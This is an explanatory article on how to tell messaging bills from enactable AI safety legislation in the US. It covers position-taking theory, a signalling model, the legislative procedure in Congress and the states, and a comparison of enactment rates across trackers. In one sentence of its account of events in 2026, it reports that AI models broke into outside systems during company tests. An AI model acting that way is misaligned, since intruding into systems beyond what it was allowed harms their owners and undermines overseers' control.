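# Messaging bills and enactable law in AI safety legislation

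## What messaging bills are and how a bill becomes law

A messaging bill is one that sponsors introduce to show where they stand, without expecting it to become law. An enactable bill could win the votes and signature it needs under the present balance of power. American legislators write both kinds about artificial intelligence. The two look alike on the page because each has a number, a sponsor, a title and clauses that would be binding if they took effect.

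Legislators introduce far more AI bills than they pass. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counts 1,208 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, of which 144 became law. By mid-September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none of them had reached the House floor when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) was published that same week.

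The number of bills is therefore a poor guide to how much law will follow. If the number doubles in a year, twice as much law may be on the way, or twice as many legislators may want something on AI to show their voters. Distinguishing between the two requires some understanding of why a legislator would write a bill that cannot pass and what can stop a bill from becoming law.

### Why legislators write bills that cannot pass

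The usual starting point is the political scientist David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), which describes three activities members of Congress engage in to get re-elected. Advertising is spreading a member's name in messages with little issue content. Credit-claiming is acting so that people believe the member is personally responsible for making the government do something they want. Position-taking is the "public enunciation of a judgmental statement" on something political actors care about.

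A member of Congress can claim credit only for an outcome, such as a finished dam, though Mayhew notes that members also get credit for dams they had nothing to do with. Taking a position requires no outcome. Mayhew calls the position taker "a speaker rather than a doer" and writes that "the position itself is the political commodity". His examples include floor speeches, newsletters, and *Playboy* articles. He also cites James Vardaman, a Mississippi senator who campaigned for years on repealing the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids denying the vote on grounds of race.

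Mayhew also explains why members tend to take positions on large national questions. A member who tells an audience "I am responsible for passing a bill to curb inflation" will meet disbelief, because Congress has 535 members and voters have no easy way to check who did what. AI safety looks like this kind of question, because there is no local project to point to and many members share responsibility. But a member can believably claim credit for blocking a bill in subcommittee or adding an amendment if the audience is an interest group that follows committee work closely and has money or volunteers to give. AI developers and safety organisations are plausibly such an audience, so the same member may be taking positions for the public while claiming credit with these groups.

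*Credit Claiming* (2025) combines survey experiments with data on social media posts and email newsletters by members of Congress. Survey respondents did not distinguish messages that only staked out a position from messages in which members described taking action, and even ineffective legislators claimed credit at high rates. If the survey result holds in practice, a sponsor gets roughly as much credit from voters for a doomed bill as for real work on one that could pass, with much less effort.

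Position-taking can still be useful. Mayhew thought that members in electoral danger might try out new issues and so show other politicians which ones are usable. His example is Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, who launched hunger as an issue in 1969. Someone who introduces an AI bill with no chance of passing may be doing the same.

Frances Lee's *Insecure Majorities* (2016) shifts the focus from individual members, Mayhew's subject, to parties. *Virtue Signaling* (Gibbs and Cameron, 2020) quotes Lee's three criteria for a "message vote": the party that brings the proposal to the floor supports it, the other party opposes it, and nobody expects it to become law. The standard example is the Republican campaign against the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Gibbs and Cameron count the House's failure to override Obama's veto of a repeal bill in early 2016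 as the sixty-third defeat for repeal legislation that House Republicans had passed. According to LegBranch's *Honest messengers*, such votes most often happen when a partisan proposal comes up in one chamber while the rival party controls the other chamber or the White House.

Lee's explanation is competition for control of Congress. Between 1933 and 1981 Democrats held both chambers with only two short breaks, and neither party thought much about winning or losing a majority. From 1980 to 2016 the Senate changed hands seven times. When control is always within reach, each party gains from making the other look bad, and loses some of that advantage by helping the other pass a law. Lee adds that parties with more institutional power put more weight on legislating, and parties with less put more on messaging. The sponsor's party and what it controls therefore give a useful first guess about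 whether an AI bill is meant to become law or to send a message.

Lee's marks need some care when applied to AI bills. They describe votes that a party stages on the floor, and most AI bills never come close to a floor vote. Quite a few also have sponsors from both parties, so they lack the mark of party opposition even when nobody expects them to pass. The mark that matters for the definition used here is the expectation of failure, which is also the hardest to see. Lee writes that incentives and strategies "cannot be observed directly". *Insecure Majorities* infers them by combining what members and staff admit with evidence from internal party debates, the growth of press offices, and patterns in amendments and votes. Anyone sorting AI bills has to rely on similarly indirect evidence.

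### Why anyone believes the message

*Message Legislation and the Politics of Virtue Signaling* (Gibbs, Crosson and Cameron, 2021) uses a formal model to explain why a bill might impress voters who know it has no chance of passing.

A voter dislikes an existing policy. The voter's representative is either a "zealot", who dislikes it just as much, or a "slacker", who mostly wants to stay in office. The voter initially considers the two equally likely. Everyone knows that a veto player, meaning someone whose agreement a bill needs, will block any change this term. The representative can still introduce repeal bills, each of which takes an amount *k* of time and effort. The voter may or may not notice the bills, and then chooses between the incumbent and a challenger who is equally likely to be either type. After the election, repeal may become possible, in which case only a zealot will repeal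 the policy.

The doomed bills carry information only if a slacker would not copy them, so the zealot has to introduce enough of them to make copying not worthwhile. That number is *n\** = *B\**/*k*, rounded up, where *B\** is what the extra chance of re-election is worth to someone who cares only about office, and *k* is what a legislator gives up to introduce each bill. Suppose, for illustration, that messaging raises the chance of re-election from 40 to 60 per cent, office is worth 100 units, and *k* is 8. Then *B\** is 0.2 × 100 = 20, and 20/8 is 2.5, so the zealot introduces three bills and gives up 24 units. A slacker would also have to give up 24 units to gain 20, and so does not copy them. The zealot loses 4 units too, counting only the value of office, and so introduces the bills only if the better chance of being in office when the window opens is worth at least 4.

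If a member's staff can put together an AI bill in an afternoon (*k* is tiny), a voter can infer almost nothing about the member's commitment from a single bill. The zealot then needs many bills, or more demanding acts, to stand out.

Gibbs and colleagues then tested the model on 1,007 bills from the Congresses of 2007 to 2016, estimating where each bill and the existing policy sat on a political scale. Most of the bills were not viable, meaning they could not have won a majority and got past the veto players. Representatives were much more likely to sponsor non-viable bills on topics that mattered a great deal in their districts, and members whose views lay far from existing policy did more messaging. The model also implies more messaging when a window is likely to open soon, but the data showed no statistically significant rise. The sample is a small part of what members introduced in those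 ten years, limited to bills whose position the political scientists could estimate, so the finding that most bills are not viable may not hold for Congress as a whole.

In Gibbs and Cameron's earlier version of the model, voters learn from message bills whom to trust when a chance to change the law comes. But time spent on these bills may leave less time to prepare a workable replacement.

### Bills between the two ends

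Most bills fall somewhere between pure messaging and enactable law, partly because a sponsor's hopes don't determine whether a bill can pass. A sponsor may sincerely want a law that has no chance, and a bill drafted for a press release may turn out to appeal to the committee chair. Many sponsors want their bill to become law but would settle for a hearing, and they expect to try again in two years.

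A messaging bill can also become enactable when the veto players change. Repeal of the Affordable Care Act could not become law while Obama held the veto. The idea had hardly changed by the time Republicans held the White House and both chambers, but it could now pass, and in July 2017 it failed in the Senate by a single vote. In other cases the veto players stay the same, and the sponsor makes the bill enactable by dropping the clause that a chair or an industry cannot accept.

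It is just as common for a bill with a real path to enactment to lose it, which can happen when a partner in the other party walks away or negotiations run out of time. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, described an effort at that point in late September, when it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Because a bill's prospects can change, a label such as "messaging" should include the date it was applied.

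### A bill's way through Congress

The stages below follow the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Many bills do not go through these stages in order, according to the guide. Some skip committee, and the text of one bill can end up in another. The standard path still shows where bills stop.

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. The member's staff usually take the idea to the chamber's Legislative Counsel, nonpartisan lawyers who turn it into statutory language, and may send a "Dear Colleague" letter asking other members to co-sponsor. In the House, the member then submits the bill electronically or drops it into a wooden box called the hopper. The bill gets a number that starts with H.R. in the House or S. in the Senate. Nobody has to approve any of this, so introduction alone is weak evidence.

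Next, the Speaker of the House, on the parliamentarian's advice, refers the bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it. The Senate nearly always refers a bill to one committee, chosen by the bill's main subject. Referral is routine, but the committee chair, who belongs to the majority party, then decides which bills get any attention. Most get none, because committees receive far more bills than they could pursue in detail.

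An interested chair may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses speak for and against the bill. Hearings give a bill publicity, but a bill can advance without one, and holding one does not commit anyone to act on the bill. The important step is the markup, where committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill to the full chamber. According to the guide, committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority for the bill, so a markup is a sign that someone with power over the agenda thinks the bill has the votes.

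Reported bills go on a calendar, and many stay there until the Congress ends. The eleven AI bills that Saxena counted had got this far at most. In the House, majority party leaders choose what comes off the calendar, and they have two main ways to bring it to a vote:

- Under suspension of the rules, debate lasts at most 40 minutes, members cannot offer amendments on the floor, and passage takes two-thirds of those voting (290 if all 435 members vote). Most bills that the House considers go this way, and the threshold means that they need support from both parties.
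- Under a special rule, the Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four, proposes terms of debate for one particular bill. The House adopts the rule and then passes the bill by simple majority. A united majority party can do all this without a single vote from the other side, which makes it a good vehicle for party priorities and for message votes alike.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where the rules give a simple majority no way to end debate on most questions. Opponents can therefore filibuster a bill, holding it up indefinitely or threatening to. Ending a filibuster requires cloture, in which sixteen senators sign a motion and three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 senators, must vote for it two days of session later. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. The final vote needs only a simple majority, but a bill with 55 supporters will normally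 never reach it. Some measures, including certain budget bills, follow special statutory procedures instead.

Because cloture takes days of floor time, the Senate does much of its work by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to take up or pass a bill, and it does so if nobody objects. A single objection blocks the request. A senator who warns the leadership of an objection in advance has placed a "hold".

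In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance the AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, and failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection stopped a similar request at the end of the month, for an AI safety bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Two other Warner bills, on health care cybersecurity and on customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate and went to the House. A blocked request shows very little about a bill's support, since one senator can block a bill that the other 99 favour. It also takes the sponsor only minutes and puts the objector's name on the record, which suits a senator who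 is messaging and one who hopes that opponents will not think the bill worth a fight equally well.

A bill that passes one chamber has to pass the other in exactly the same words. Usually the second chamber accepts the text. If it makes changes, the two can send amended versions back and forth or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise, which both must then approve. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the president does nothing, it becomes law without a signature, except in certain cases where Congress has adjourned. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Overrides are rare, so in practice sponsors have to bargain with the White House well before the bill arrives there.

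All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. Unfinished bills die when it ends, and a sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce the text under a new number. Gibbs and colleagues give the example of Rob Woodall, a Georgia Republican who did not sit on the committee that writes tax law but introduced the Fair Tax Act, a plan to abolish the federal income tax, in five consecutive Congresses. His proposal therefore counts five times in a tally of bills.

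### Where the states differ

A state bill follows the same outline, with the governor in the president's place, but the calendar is different. Most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, while New Jersey and Virginia start theirs in even-numbered years. In many states with two-year sessions, a bill that stalls in the first year carries over to the second and can still pass. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold a regular session only every other year. In Texas the session lasts at most 140 days, and a bill that doesn't pass in that time has to wait for the next one.

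Legislatures also differ in how freely members introduce bills. *More than 1000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compared state bills on the five most common AI topics in 2025. New York legislators considered 76 and passed relatively few, while Texas legislators considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter. Introduction is therefore a weaker sign that a bill will become law in New York than in Texas. Texas's short session may be part of the reason, though the two states differ in many other ways.

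Most state senates have no equivalent of the US Senate's routine 60-vote hurdle, and in many states one party holds both chambers and the governorship (a "trifecta"). Because fewer people or groups can block a bill, more depends on the governor. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed 13 AI bills and vetoed several others that unions had backed, including one to restrict replacing mental health workers with AI. His party controlled the legislature too. Most governors can also strike single items from spending bills, which the president cannot do.

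### The wave of AI bills, 2023 to December 2026

The growth began in the states, where MultiState counted fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and about 1,200 in 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, reports more than 1,500 in 45 states for the 2026 sessions. Only a small share of these bills were frontier AI legislation, which places duties on developers of the most capable models because of severe or catastrophic risks. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) found that companion chatbots were the year's busiest topic, with over 100 bills and 14 laws by July, while broad laws against algorithmic discrimination had nearly collapsed. California and New York enacted frontier laws in 2025, and Illinois legislators passed a frontier bill in 2026. Meanwhile, federal officials pushed for preemption,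 in which federal law overrides state law. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and that December President Trump ordered a task force to challenge such laws in court.

Pressure on Congress peaked later. In September 2026 AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month, Lau and colleagues report, and the White House settled for a voluntary accord with the companies. By early October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described "a plethora of legislative ideas", each with a claim to be the way forward. The November elections then gave Democrats both chambers from January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)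 notes that their 56 Senate seats leave them short of 60. On 4 December, with a month left in the sitting Congress, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills there, one of them still a discussion draft. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws standing, which the newsletter calls "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

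## Counting how often AI bills become law

The enactment rate for AI bills is the number that became law divided by the number introduced. It can serve as a base rate, a first estimate of a bill's chance of becoming law. This estimate uses only the record of similar bills, before considering the bill's sponsor or text.

Estimates of the share of AI bills that become law range from 2 per cent to more than 15 per cent. Part of that gap exists because states pass a larger share of their bills than Congress does. The rest comes from disagreement about what to count in the numerator and denominator.

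### All bills in Congress

The 118th Congress, the last complete one, sat from January 2023 to January 2025. The National Archives' *118th Congress* list ends with Public Law 118-274, so 274 bills became law. Rogers (2025), writing for the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, puts the number introduced at 19,316. That means 1.4 per cent of the bills introduced became law.

Rogers gets 3.3 per cent by counting 636 measures as passed. That is more than twice the number of public laws, probably because the count includes resolutions. A simple resolution needs the agreement of only one chamber and never goes to the president or becomes law. It usually honours somebody, expresses an opinion or settles the chamber's own business. Trackers often still mark it as "passed" or even "enacted". Quorum (2025), a public affairs software company, reported that 133 of the 5,402 pieces of legislation introduced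 in the first hundred days of the 119th Congress were enacted, or 2.5 per cent. Of those, 131 were resolutions. Counting only the two bills gives 0.04 per cent. A later count by Rogers (2025) has 274 "successful" measures out of 11,815 in 2025, and many of the 274 were ceremonial (the match with the earlier 274 is a coincidence). The National Archives' *119th Congress* list has 72 public laws for that session.

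The date of the count matters just as much. National Journal's *2023 legislative record and key events for the 118th Congress* (2024) showed 34 laws from 10,762 introduced measures at the end of that Congress's first year, or 0.3 per cent. By late March 2024, Quorum's figures for PolitiFact showed 42 laws from 11,877 measures, still below 0.4 per cent. Congress then enacted another 232 laws in a little over nine months, and the final rate was four times as high. A rate taken halfway through a Congress will nearly always be too low, because bills take time to pass and Congress leaves much of its work to the end.

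The 119th Congress has not finished yet. The National Archives' *Public Laws* page lists 77 laws for the second session up to 23 November 2026, which makes 149 with the first session's 72. Congress.wiki's *Legislation Success Rates*, an unofficial page, listed 14,757 introduced measures by the middle of the year. Dividing the laws by the measures gives a success rate of 1.0 per cent. Measures introduced since the summer lower that rate, and a busy December could raise it. Congress.wiki gives the rate as 0.05 per cent, which would mean about seven laws, so it is worth recalculating any published percentage before quoting it.

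Rates also vary from one Congress to the next. Brookings (2024) tracks the share of bills and joint resolutions introduced in the Senate that pass the Senate, which is much easier than becoming law. The share was 10 per cent in 2011–12, 20 per cent in 2013–14 and 9 per cent in 2021–22. Some of the later fall came from a rise in the number of measures introduced, from 3,038 in 2013–14 to 5,428 in 2021–22. If the Senate had passed 618 measures in 2021–22, as it did in 2013–14, the rate would still have dropped to 11 per cent. An increase in messaging bills lowers an enactment rate in the same way, even if serious bills become law as often as before.

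### AI bills in Congress

For a 2025 poster, *From Proposals to Enactment*, Khan, Rushdi and Akengin collected 150 federal AI bills from 2017 to August 2025. Three (2.0 per cent) had passed, none of them on AI safety. Another 89 had stalled in committee, and 26 had seen no action after introduction.

The poster's headline figure is an "action rate" of 4.23 per cent, against 6.25 per cent for all bills. Khan and colleagues define this rate as passed bills plus declined bills, divided by all bills proposed. But they count three passed and one declined out of 150, which gives 2.67 per cent. A rate of 4.23 per cent would fit 6 bills out of 142 or 3 out of 71, but neither pair appears on the poster. The outcome categories also add up to 146 bills instead of 150. The count of three passed bills may well be right, but the comparison with 6.25 per cent is not safe to use until someone reproduces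 it. Even a correct action rate would differ from the enactment rate, because it also counts bills that Congress votes down.

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) made a broader count in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*. To check their records while building PolicyCast, a dataset for testing forecasts by language models, they scanned the government's bill-status files for the six Congresses since 2015. Of 82,967 bills, 558 had titles that matched AI, and 14 of those (2.5 per cent) became law.

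The two rates are close, but neither is precise. One more or one fewer law would change the poster's figure by two-thirds of a percentage point. If one treats the 150 bills as a sample of AI bills in general, three successes give a 95 per cent interval of 0.7 to 5.7 per cent for the underlying rate. For 14 out of 558, the interval is 1.5 to 4.2 per cent. Both rates are a little above the 1.4 per cent for all measures in the 118th Congress, but this is weak evidence that AI bills do better than others, because the AI counts pool several Congresses and the 19,316 measures counted for the 118th probably include resolutions that could never become law.

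The number of AI bills depends on how they are counted. The poster reports 150 over more than eight years, while MultiState's *AI Legislation, By The Numbers* reported 108 in Congress in 2024 alone by mid-May, none of them enacted. A title search finds bills that name the technology but misses AI clauses in a defence authorisation. *From Proposal to Passage* (2026), by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that follows data and AI law, applies a much stricter test, which counts only laws with direct or indirect implications for private companies that develop or deploy AI. Only one federal law met that test from 2023 to 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes.

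Some of the bills counted as not enacted became law under another bill number, so a 2 per cent enactment rate doesn't mean that the other 98 per cent were messaging bills.

### Bills that become law inside other bills

All the rates above track bills by number, so a senator's bill counts as a failure even if a committee copies it into a larger bill that passes. According to a footnote, National Journal's count of 34 laws leaves out bills enacted as part of other legislation.

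Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) tried to count these hitchhikers in *More Effective Than We Thought*. They explain their method in LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* and compare it to plagiarism detection. In an earlier study of the Affordable Care Act, they used a computer to compare the wording of each section of the law with that of each section of every unenacted bill from the same Congress. Closely similar wording pointed to a possible source.

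That search found hundreds of connections. The law is about 900 pages long, but the bill whose number it carries, H.R. 3590, began as seven pages on mortgage assistance for service personnel. Several provisions came from Republican bills, including one on nursing home transparency, although no Republican voted for the act.

For their 2020 article, Casas and colleagues searched two decades of lawmaking for "hitchhikers", whole bills that became law by being inserted into other bills. About half of all the bills that became law did so this way. When hitchhikers were counted, twice as many members of Congress had at least one success, and the sponsors of hitchhikers were much more likely to be ordinary members or to belong to the minority party. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own. One reason is that the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House,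 so a Senate bill that raises money can become law only inside a House bill. The Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* for 2024, which shows 78 Senate bills and 159 House bills becoming law, therefore probably understates what senators achieved.

Suppose a senator's four-section bill on AI testing dies in committee, but all four sections are enacted almost word for word in that year's defence act. The bill is a failure if we count by bill number, but a success if we match its text. If the defence act includes only one of the four sections, the bill is not a complete hitchhiker, so both methods count it as a failure even though that section is now law. The study also left out text that became law in a later Congress. For both reasons, it probably underestimates how much failed bills contribute to law.

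If half of all successful bills are hitchhikers, enacted as part of other bills, then a rate based on stand-alone laws counts only half the successes. Doubling the 118th Congress's 274 laws gives roughly 550 successful bills, a rate of 2.8 per cent. Doubling the 14 AI laws that Le and colleagues found gives 28, or 5.0 per cent. The adjustment is rough because the ratio comes from bills on every subject and from Congresses before 2020. The share of hitchhikers may be higher or lower among AI bills.

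A starting estimate is 2 or 2.5 per cent for the chance that the president will sign a particular bill, and about 5 per cent for the chance that its rules will take effect in some form. The 89 bills that the 2025 poster lists as stalled in committee may include a few whose text is already in force.

Hitchhiking also makes the number of laws a poor measure of how much Congress has legislated. The defence authorisation of December 2025 ran to 1,259 pages, as The Fulcrum noted, but it counts as one law, the same as the two-page act of November 2026 that adjusts veterans' compensation to the cost of living.

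State legislatures also fold the contents of failed bills into other bills. Inside Investigator (2024) reported that Connecticut's legislative research office had traced at least 122 bills from the 2024 sessions into 33 others. All 122 had received a public hearing but never left their first committee. Concepts from more than two dozen bills went into a single act on state borrowing. The office counted similar ideas as well as identical wording, so its test was looser than the one for Congress.

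### AI bills in the states

MultiState counted 1,208 state AI bills in 2025, of which 144 (11.9 per cent) became law. In 2024, 99 of 635 did (15.6 per cent). The rate fell even though the number of laws rose by 45 per cent, because the number of bills nearly doubled. AI bills do not seem unusually unlikely to become law, since MultiState estimates that fewer than 15 per cent of all state bills do.

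Counts taken partway through the year understate how many AI bills become law. In May 2024, when 33 state legislatures had already finished, MultiState counted 40 laws from 616 bills, or 6.5 per cent, and expected the number of laws to rise, "but not by a significant amount". The number of laws then more than doubled. In the summer of 2025, MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) gave a figure of under 11 per cent for 1,080 bills. By November, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) listed 136 laws from 1,136 bills, which is 12 per cent, although it printed the figure as 10.

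Companion bills also lower the rate. In New York and several other states, members of the two chambers often introduce the same proposal as two bills, at most one of which becomes law. MultiState counted each pair of New York companions as one in its list of laws but as two among the introductions. If a legislature considers 100 proposals, each as a pair of bills, and enacts 10 of them, this method gives a rate of 5 per cent (10 out of 200), while counting each proposal once gives 10 per cent.

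Counts differ most because trackers define an AI bill differently. MultiState includes bills on task forces, budget items, facial recognition and self-driving cars, and only 28 of the 144 laws it counts for 2025 put specific mandates on private developers or deployers of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum uses a stricter definition and counts 27 state laws from 2023 to 2025, while MultiState counts 243 for 2024 and 2025 alone. Counts based on the same database can also differ. Of the 1,033 AI bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked in 2025, IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, reports that 589 concerned the private sector. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), the Future of Privacy Forum's review of that year, counts only 295 that put obligations on industry.

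In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) sorted 386 bills from all 50 states into three themes, using a Brookings tracker as it stood on 20 October 2025. If each bill belongs to only one theme, their figures imply that between 17 and 22 per cent had passed. Most of the rest were still active. In the theme of responsible governance, 44 of 114 bills had passed, 64 were active and only six had failed. The pass rate was therefore 39 per cent of all bills in the theme, but 88 per cent of those with an outcome. The higher figure is misleading because most failed bills die only when the session ends, so leaving out active bills leaves out most of the eventual failures.

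Another reason for care with this set is that an earlier article in the same series found no enacted laws among bills on non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material, while MultiState had already counted 68 signed deepfake bills by the summer of 2025, most of them on sexual deepfakes. The two trackers almost certainly don't cover the same bills.

*The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, analyses 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026 and finds that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. MultiState's 11.9 per cent is only five or six times the federal rates above. The multiple changes with the definitions, but in each of these counts state bills are several times more likely than federal ones to become law.

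Engine's count of more than 1,500 bills introduced is the fullest for the 2026 sessions, and Brennen counted 109 AI laws by 1 July. That is about 7 per cent, but the two counts use different definitions, and Brennen's stops before California's governor signs most of the state's bills. Brennen's centre at New York University counted 121 laws by 1 July 2025 and 159 by the end of that year. If 2026 followed the same course, the total would grow from 109 to about 143, or roughly 9.5 per cent of the bills introduced.

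Some states let bills carry over from one year to the next, which makes any single year's rate less exact. According to MultiState, 23 states allowed this from 2025 to 2026. A bill introduced in one of those states in March 2025 and signed in May 2026 counts as a 2025 introduction and a 2026 law.

| Count | Bills | Laws | Rate | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118th Congress, all measures | 19,316 | 274 | 1.4% | Probably includes resolutions |
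| 119th Congress, to November 2026 | 14,757 | 149 | 1.0% | Still sitting; introductions only to mid-2026 |
| Federal AI bills, Khan and colleagues | 150 | 3 | 2.0% | Very few successes |
| Federal AI bills, Le and colleagues | 558 | 14 | 2.5% | Matched by title |
| State AI bills 2024, MultiState | 635 | 99 | 15.6% | Broad definition |
| State AI bills 2025, MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% | Companion bills counted twice |
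| State AI bills 2025, Denford and colleagues | 386 | about 66–86 | 17–22% | Range inferred; most bills pending |
| State AI bills 2025, Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 20 | 9.5% | Nine bills still unsigned |
| State AI bills 2026, Engine and Brennen | over 1,500 | 109 | about 7% | Laws only to 1 July |

### One set of bills, three rates

The 210 bills in the review by Gluck and colleagues show how much the counting rule matters when the bills stay the same. The bills come from 42 states and could directly or indirectly affect private companies. The review is much shorter than MultiState's list because it leaves out changes to criminal law and bills on subjects such as elections and housing.

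As of October 2025, 20 of the 210 bills had passed both chambers. Gluck and colleagues call all 20 "enacted", but governors had signed only 11. The other nine, eight from California and one from New York, were waiting for a decision.

Two months later, five of the California bills were on MultiState's November list of new laws: SB 53 on frontier models, SB 243 on companion chatbots, AB 316, AB 489 and AB 853. New York's frontier bill, the RAISE Act, became law at the end of the year, bringing the total to 17 laws. The remaining three California bills, SB 7, SB 11 and AB 1064, are not on the list and count as failures here.

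| Counting rule | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both chambers by October 2025 | 20 | 9.5% |
| Signed by October 2025 | 11 | 5.2% |
| Law by the end of 2025 | 17 | 8.1% |

The first rule counts a bill as law once the legislature passes it, before the governor has signed it, and was wrong about three of nine bills. The second counts every unsigned bill as a failure and was wrong about six. Only the third gives final outcomes, but it misses any bill carried over into 2026.

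One of the 17 was used to pass other proposals. New York's rules for AI companions became law as part of the state budget, so a separate bill with the same rules would look like a failure in any count by bill number.

The denominator also needs checking. The 210 bills include some that deal only with the government's own use of AI, but the list of 20 leaves out such laws. About 160 of the 210 put obligations on industry, and 17 out of 160 is 10.6 per cent. Gluck and colleagues also break down enacted bills of every kind by the sponsor's party, with 59.5 per cent from Democrats and 40.5 per cent from Republicans. Those shares are impossible with 20 bills, because each bill would account for five percentage points. They require at least 37 enacted bills, which would be 18 per cent of the 210.

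Of these figures, the best starting point for a new state bill that would regulate AI companies is 17 out of 160, or about one in nine. Nearly all the outcomes are final, and both numbers cover roughly the same kind of bill.

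## Judging whether a bill is meant to pass

A base rate describes a class of bills, so it can't show what the sponsors of one bill expect. Sponsors rarely admit that a bill is hopeless, so a reader has to infer what they expect from what they do. The model by Gibbs and colleagues sets out what a legislator can gain from a bill that everyone knows will fail. Effort that brings none of those gains is therefore better evidence that the sponsor wants the bill to become law.

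### When a doomed bill is a credible signal

The full version of the model puts a number on each part of the story about zealots, slackers and voters:

- *λ* is how much the voter and the zealot dislike the existing policy.
- *ρ* is the chance that the veto player gives way after the election.
- *ζ* is the chance that the voter notices the legislator's bills.
- *b* is the value of holding office, and *k* is the cost of introducing one bill.

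The voter also likes or dislikes the incumbent for reasons unrelated to the policy. This feeling has a probability distribution *F*, which is symmetric around zero.

A voter who sees enough doomed bills concludes that the incumbent is a zealot. The challenger is a zealot only half the time, so keeping the incumbent raises the chance of repeal from *ρ*/2 to *ρ*, which is worth *λρ*/2 to the voter. The incumbent then wins unless the voter's dislike outweighs that amount, so the chance of winning is *F*(*λρ*/2). If the voter notices nothing, the chance is one half. Putting the two together gives the messaging incumbent's chance of re-election:

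*P\** = *ζF*(*λρ*/2) + (1 − *ζ*)/2

An incumbent who introduces no bills wins with probability 1 − *P\**. Messaging therefore adds 2*P\** − 1 to the chance of re-election, and its value to someone who cares only about office is:

*B\** = *b*(2*P\** − 1)

The zealot needs *n\** = *B\**/*k* bills, rounded up, as in the simpler version.

Suppose that *λ* is 2, *ρ* and *ζ* are both 0.5, *b* is 10, *k* is 1 and *F* is the standard normal distribution. Then *λρ*/2 is 0.5 and *F*(0.5) is 0.691, so *P\** is 0.596. Messaging adds 0.191 to the chance of re-election. *B\** is 1.915, so the zealot has to introduce two bills.

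A zealot who introduces two bills gives up 2 units and gains only 1.915 in office value, a net loss of 0.085. But the zealot also cares about repeal, and the better chance of being in office to carry it out is worth (*λρ*/2)(2*P\** − 1), or 0.096, which more than offsets the loss. A messaging equilibrium therefore exists in which zealots introduce two bills, slackers introduce none, and neither type would gain by switching.

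The margin is thin, though. If *ζ* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, *B\** becomes 2.30 and the zealot needs three bills. The shortfall of 0.70 then exceeds the policy gain of 0.115, so the messaging equilibrium disappears. Even with the original numbers, the model has a second equilibrium in which nobody introduces a doomed bill and voters learn nothing. The model is more useful for its reasoning than for predicting how many bills a legislator will write.

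The electoral reward depends entirely on voters noticing, so if *ζ* is zero, *B\** is zero too. A press conference can win votes, but a month spent settling a definition with committee staff mostly can't. Such hidden work therefore suggests that a sponsor wants the bill to pass, but it doesn't prove it, since donors and interest groups may notice what ordinary voters miss.

### What the test on real bills measured

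Gibbs and colleagues could not observe what sponsors expected, so they classified bills by their position. They counted a bill as messaging if it would bring policy no closer to what the pivotal politician wants. The pivotal politician is the one whose agreement decides whether the bill passes, such as the sixtieth senator.

Whether a strict bill can pass depends on what the pivotal senator prefers. For example, AI policy could be scored from 0 (no federal rules) to 10 (a complete ban), with existing policy at 0. A pivotal senator who prefers 4 would vote for a bill at 7 despite finding it too strict, because the bill is three points from that preference and existing policy is four points away. A bill at 9 is five points away and fails. If the pivotal senator prefers 1 instead, even a mild bill at 2 fails, because it is no closer to that preference than existing policy is.

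This method classifies bills by their prospects, so a hopeless bill counts as messaging even if its sponsor believes it will pass. The finding that most of the 1,007 bills were not viable therefore doesn't show that most sponsors expected their bills to fail.

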